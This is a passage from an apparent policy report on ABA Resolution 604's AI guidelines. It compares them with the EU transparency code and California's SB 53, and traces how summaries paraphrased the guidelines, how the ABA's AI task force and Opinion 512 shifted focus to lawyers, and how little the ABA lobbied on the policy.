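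Under a voluntary code of practice, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Transparency Chapter*, companies that sign keep each version of the documentation until ten years after the model's release and normally answer other companies' requests within 14 days. The AI Office must give a legal basis and a purpose for its own requests and may ask only for what is strictly necessary. The code only encourages companies to consider publishing more.

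California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, with some provisions following later, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a report with each new model on its intended uses and any restrictions, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The law does not require a record of the training data or of design choices in general.

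Large developers usually send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of the risks from models they use internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. When there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which reach $1 million per violation.

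*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an approach in which companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

California also handles trade secrets better than the ABA did. A developer may redact trade secrets from a published document, but it must tell readers what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing them, and must keep the full version for five years.

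Neither law would help the women in the loan example much. The bank's scoring model is too specialized to fall under the EU's duties on general-purpose models and far too small to fall under California's law. If the bank had built its system on a general-purpose model, EU law would entitle the bank, but not its customers, to information about that model.

Congress may also limit what states can require. The FRONTIER Act, a bill still pending in late November 2026, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). One of its two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, has since proposed letting more protective state laws stand. The bill would leave in place rules for organizations that deploy AI, so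 a state could still require the bank to keep its records.

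## Reception and use in lobbying

The first outside responses to Resolution 604 disagreed about its main audience. EPIC, the privacy advocacy group, published a short notice on 8 February 2023, two days after the vote. EPIC restated the guidelines and called the appeal to Congress, federal agencies and the states the most significant part. That emphasis suits EPIC because it regularly files comments, testifies and writes court briefs on AI, and can cite the country's largest lawyers' association when it asks for rules.

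Lynn White, a business consultant, described the resolution on the Federalist Society's blog on 10 July 2023. White took no position on the guidelines but noted that they focus on technology organizations. In a later Federalist Society post, *ABA Creates Artificial Intelligence Task Force*, White presented the ABA's new AI task force as the ABA president's answer to Al Harvey's call for "a seat at the table".

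The Maryland State Bar Association treated the resolution as advice for lawyers. It told members that the ABA had written the resolution for "lawyers, firms, vendors, software developers, and other AI stakeholders", although the guidelines do not mention lawyers or law firms. It advised Maryland lawyers to help clients align the design of their AI with the ABA's principles and to review contracts with particular care when a client buys an AI platform.

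This advice may be the most direct way to turn the resolution into an enforceable duty. A hospital's lawyer could ask the vendor of a diagnostic program to promise in the contract to let doctors override the program and to keep records of its design. If the vendor agreed, the hospital could sue over a breach, whatever Congress or the state did.

None of these responses criticized the guidelines, but all of them are short notices. Citations in court opinions, law reviews or government documents would be better evidence of influence.

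### Paraphrases that changed the guidelines

Several summaries departed from the adopted text. They include *ABA House Implements 3 Key Guidelines for Enhanced AI Utilization*, on the legal trade site JDJournal, and *As AI transforms the landscape, the ABA provides trusted guidance*, a 2026 ABA Journal column by the ABA's lobbying staff, the Governmental Affairs Office.

| Adopted text | Paraphrase | Where it appeared |
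|---|---|---|
| Developers "should ensure" human control | Developers "must ensure" it | JDJournal |
| "human authority, oversight, and control" | "meaningful human authority and oversight" | ABA Journal, 2026 column |
| "reasonable measures to mitigate against that harm or injury" | "reasonable steps to prevent harm or injury" | ABA Journal, 2023 news report |
| People and organizations "should be accountable" unless they took reasonable measures | Developers should "include accountability measures" if they have not taken reasonable steps | Federalist Society; MSBA |

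The change from "should" to "must" misstates the resolution's force, because a reader could take a recommendation for a legal duty.

The change from "mitigate against" to "prevent" is smaller. A bank whose fraud software sometimes freezes the wrong accounts might run a hotline that restores them within an hour. The hotline reduces the harm but does not prevent it. It could count as a reasonable measure under the adopted text, but under the paraphrase the bank would have to show that it had tried to avoid wrongful freezes. The paraphrase therefore narrows the excuse. But people often use the awkward phrase "mitigate against" to mean "work against", so some delegates may also have understood it as prevention. The 2026 column also uses "prevent".

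Adding "meaningful" makes a larger difference. The text the House adopted leaves open whether a recruiter may click through every rejection unread. Few people would call that meaningful oversight, so the Governmental Affairs Office's column is stricter on this point. The column is also weaker in one respect because it drops "control", which matters when a system acts quickly and the person watching it has no way to stop it.

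The same column limits accountability to "legally cognizable harm", although the House had included other consequences. It also omits the appeal to Congress, federal agencies and the states, which is strange in a column about lobbying because that appeal is the part a lobbyist would use.

The paraphrase in the Federalist Society's post and the MSBA's notice changes the resolution the most. The House adopted a principle about who should be accountable for harm, but the paraphrase describes accountability as something developers add to a product, and only if they have been careless. It omits companies that merely use an AI system. The wording in the post and the notice is almost identical, so they probably have a common origin and count as one misreading.

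The ABA Journal's 2023 report also makes a smaller mistake in crediting the appeal to lawmakers to the Cybersecurity Legal Task Force. The task force drafted the appeal, but the House of Delegates adopted it as ABA policy.

### From AI developers to lawyers' own use of AI

Mary Smith became president of the ABA in August 2023 and soon announced a Task Force on Law and Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Lucy Thomson, who had introduced Resolution 604. According to ABA Journal, Smith had spent several months planning the task force with Thomson and Laura Possessky, another technology lawyer. It began with 17 members, a 13-member advisory council and seven special advisers.

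The task force's mission covered the legal profession, the trustworthy development and use of AI, and ways to address AI risks. This was broad enough to include the subject of Resolution 604. Its first program was a webinar on NIST's AI risk management framework, which the resolution's drafters had also cited. Over the next two years, however, the task force worked mostly on how lawyers, judges and law schools should handle AI.

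The American Bar Association published the task force's first annual report, *Addressing the Legal Challenges of AI*, in August 2024. Six of its eight subject chapters concern lawyers, courts, legal education or access to justice. The task force listed a webinar series, a book on AI law and a survey answered by 29 law school deans or faculty members as highlights of its year. The report mentions Resolution 604 twice. The chapter on risk calls its adoption "a significant step", and a later page lists it with the ABA's two earlier AI policies.

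The chapter on governance describes a Utah law that limits companies' ability to blame generative AI for their own violations of consumer protection law. Thomson had made much the same point to the House when she spoke against shifting responsibility to an algorithm. The chapter does not connect the law with the resolution, although the law would have been a good example of a state doing what the ABA asked.

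One project was more closely related to the guideline on transparency. A working group led by Roland Trope, the other contact for delegates on Resolution 604, was examining what developers disclose about the risks and limits of generative AI. It read terms of service, transparency reports and "system cards", in which developers describe a model and its testing. The group wanted to help prospective users judge a tool and planned a white paper for the following year.

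The task force's first annual report carries a notice that neither the House of Delegates nor the Board of Governors had approved it and that it does not represent the ABA's position. Resolution 604 remains ABA policy, but the task force's comments on it are only their authors' opinions.

The ABA's best-known guidance on AI is Formal Opinion 512, on lawyers' use of generative AI. A different ABA body, the Standing Committee on Ethics and Professional Responsibility, issued it on 29 July 2024. The opinion applies the ABA's model rules of conduct to matters such as competence, client confidentiality and fees, but it does not set duties for companies that make chatbots. It is directly relevant to a lawyer who files a brief with invented cases or bills ten hours for work that a chatbot did in one.

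Formal opinions do not bind courts either, but courts have cited them as persuasive when interpreting state rules of professional conduct, according to the Governmental Affairs Office. States can discipline lawyers under those rules. Resolution 604 is not backed by comparable rules, so the opinion probably has more practical weight even though the House did not vote on it.

The task force released its second and final report, a 56-page document, in December 2025. LawNext, a legal technology news site, described its central conclusion as a shift from whether lawyers should use AI to how they should govern it. The report also presents guidelines for judges, which allow AI to assist a judge but never to replace the judge's own judgment. This form of human control is clearer than the one the House adopted for developers, because the guidelines specify who must decide and require that person to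 verify the output.

The task force asked whether the developer, the data provider, the deployer or the person who relied on an AI system's output should be liable for harm. It suggested that courts might settle many such questions case by case, without comprehensive regulation. Joe Stephens, a public defender and law professor, attributed a stronger view to the task force in Bloomberg Government's *ABA Highlights AI’s Challenges for Legal Education and Liability* (2026). He took it to believe that these problems would be solved by courts, "not by broad federal laws", and warned that waiting for courts could be risky as AI becomes more independent.

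In Resolution 604, the ABA had asked Congress and the states to act. The prediction about courts in the task force's report does not contradict that request, and the task force had no power to withdraw the request. Still, a company opposing a liability bill could quote the report against an ABA lobbyist who supported it.

The change of focus is understandable because the ABA's members are lawyers, and by June 2023 a court had already sanctioned a lawyer for misusing generative AI. The ABA also writes model rules that states adopt for lawyers, whereas it can only make requests of AI developers. The ABA's Center for Innovation has now taken over the task force's work.

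### The sponsors' plan and what the ABA did

In the form they filed with the American Bar Association, Resolution 604's sponsors promised to work with the Governmental Affairs Office to send the policy to members of Congress and state legislators. They also promised to send it to executives of large and small companies that develop or use AI. They listed no costs to the association. They encouraged the ABA to cite the policy in amicus briefs, which advise courts in cases where the ABA is not a party.

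AI was not among the legislative priorities the ABA set for the 118th Congress at the same New Orleans meeting where it adopted Resolution 604. The Federalist Society's *ABA Approves Priorities for 118th Congress* (2023) lists ten categories, including cybersecurity, immigration, legal education and judicial independence. A lobbyist might have fitted some AI issues under cybersecurity or the elimination of discrimination.

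On 23 May 2024, the ABA held a panel for congressional staff titled "AI in the Legal Profession: Crash Course for Congress" (American Bar Association, *ABA Panel Briefs Congressional Staff on Artificial Intelligence*). The speakers covered generative AI, data privacy, security risks and the technology's effect on the legal system. In 2025, the AI task force joined three other ABA bodies in a webinar on deepfakes for congressional offices. Two of them, the Cybersecurity Legal Task Force and the Standing Committee on Law and National Security, had sponsored or co-sponsored Resolution 604.

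Both events were educational. Explaining how deepfakes work is different from asking Congress to make developers keep records, but the Governmental Affairs Office argued in its 2026 column that informing lawmakers before they decide is as important as advocating adopted policy. That strategy is reasonable in a field that changes quickly, and it may have made some staff members more receptive to the guidelines.

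The column lists the 2023 policy among the ABA's positions on AI but cites no letter, agency comment, testimony or amicus brief that relies on it. This omission is only limited evidence that none exists, because the column is a short overview and the office writes about Congress and the executive branch, so the column would be unlikely to mention a mailing to state legislators or company executives.

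### A bill with its own policy behind it

The clearest case of ABA lobbying on AI legislation is its support for the NO FAKES Act, a bill from Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican. That support is based on a 2025 policy separate from Resolution 604, which calls for a federal law against using AI to copy people's voices or likenesses without their permission, with protection for free speech and privacy. Coons's office acknowledged the ABA's statement of support in an April 2025 press release, and a Senate subcommittee held a related hearing the next month.

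The bill would make people and companies liable for distributing a digital replica that they know the person depicted has not authorized. Resolution 604 would be a poor basis for supporting it because the resolution's test is whether an organization took reasonable measures. A company that carelessly distributed a fake without knowing it was fake could be accountable under the resolution, but not under the bill as the Governmental Affairs Office describes it. In its 2025 policy, the ABA addresses the same harm as the bill and asks Congress for the same kind of remedy.

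This suggests one reason the 2023 policy has been harder to use. It covers nearly every use of AI and names no bill, agency or penalty, so a lobbyist would have to argue from its general principles to a position on a particular clause. The House's later AI policy has also been more specific. In February 2026, the House adopted Resolution 508, which urges officials to prevent and reduce AI and deepfake abuse involving students, ABA Journal reported.

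AI has also been a small part of the ABA's overall lobbying. In ABA Journal's *ABA Advocacy*, the Governmental Affairs Office described its most notable successes of 2025. These include money for legal aid and public defenders, tax benefits for law firms, and a Senate vote on threats against judges, but none concerns AI. For public defense, the office could cite a letter from the ABA's president, a campaign by members and a $90 million increase in funding, but there is no record of a similar sequence for Resolution 604. The office's account of its plans for 2026, ABA Journal's *Outlook for the second session of the 119th Congress*, does not mention AI either.

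### Two openings for the 2023 policy

In April 2023, two months after the House voted, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency, asked for public comments on AI accountability, a subject central to the resolution. It received more than 1,400. The Governmental Affairs Office's column does not mention one from the ABA, but it also covers nothing else the office did in 2023, so the ABA may or may not have commented.

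Another opportunity for lobbying came in 2025, when Congress considered stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. A group of 40 state attorneys general called the proposal "sweeping and wholly destructive", according to StateScoop. The Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, according to Advocate Magazine's *AAJ lobbyists successfully fought tax on litigation funding*.

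The idea of a moratorium on state AI regulation returned that autumn, when attorneys general from both parties urged Congress not to add one to the annual defense bill, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). A coalition of state lawmakers later opposed a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*.

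Resolution 604 would have given the ABA an argument against the ten-year ban, because it urges state legislatures to write the guidelines into law and the ban would have stopped states from enforcing such laws. The argument is weaker against a federal law that sets its own standards, because the resolution also urges Congress to legislate and does not express a preference between national and state rules. If Congress enacted the three guidelines and barred states from adding to them, the ABA could cite the resolution both to support the law and to object to it.

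No ABA letter on this dispute appears to be public. The ABA may have raised the matter privately, since its lobbyists also meet with congressional staff. It does not oppose every federal limit on state laws, since it supports the NO FAKES Act, which would override future state laws on digital replicas.

### Priorities for the next Congress

The ABA is again choosing its priorities. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections, and the 120th Congress will convene in early January, with President Trump still in office. *ABA President Barbara Howard says association will continue to prioritize the defense* (Robert, 2026) focuses on voting rights, civil rights and the rule of law in its account of Howard's first months as president.

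The ABA opened a survey of its members on 6 November, due to close on 4 December, according to ABA Journal's *Help set the ABA’s new advocacy agenda in D.C* (2026). Members first ranked issues that fit the association's current priorities and policies. They then answered open questions about other subjects, including some that might require new ABA policy.

It is unclear whether AI was among the issues to rank. It was eligible because the ABA has had a general policy on AI since 2023. If it was not listed, members could add it in their answers to the open questions.
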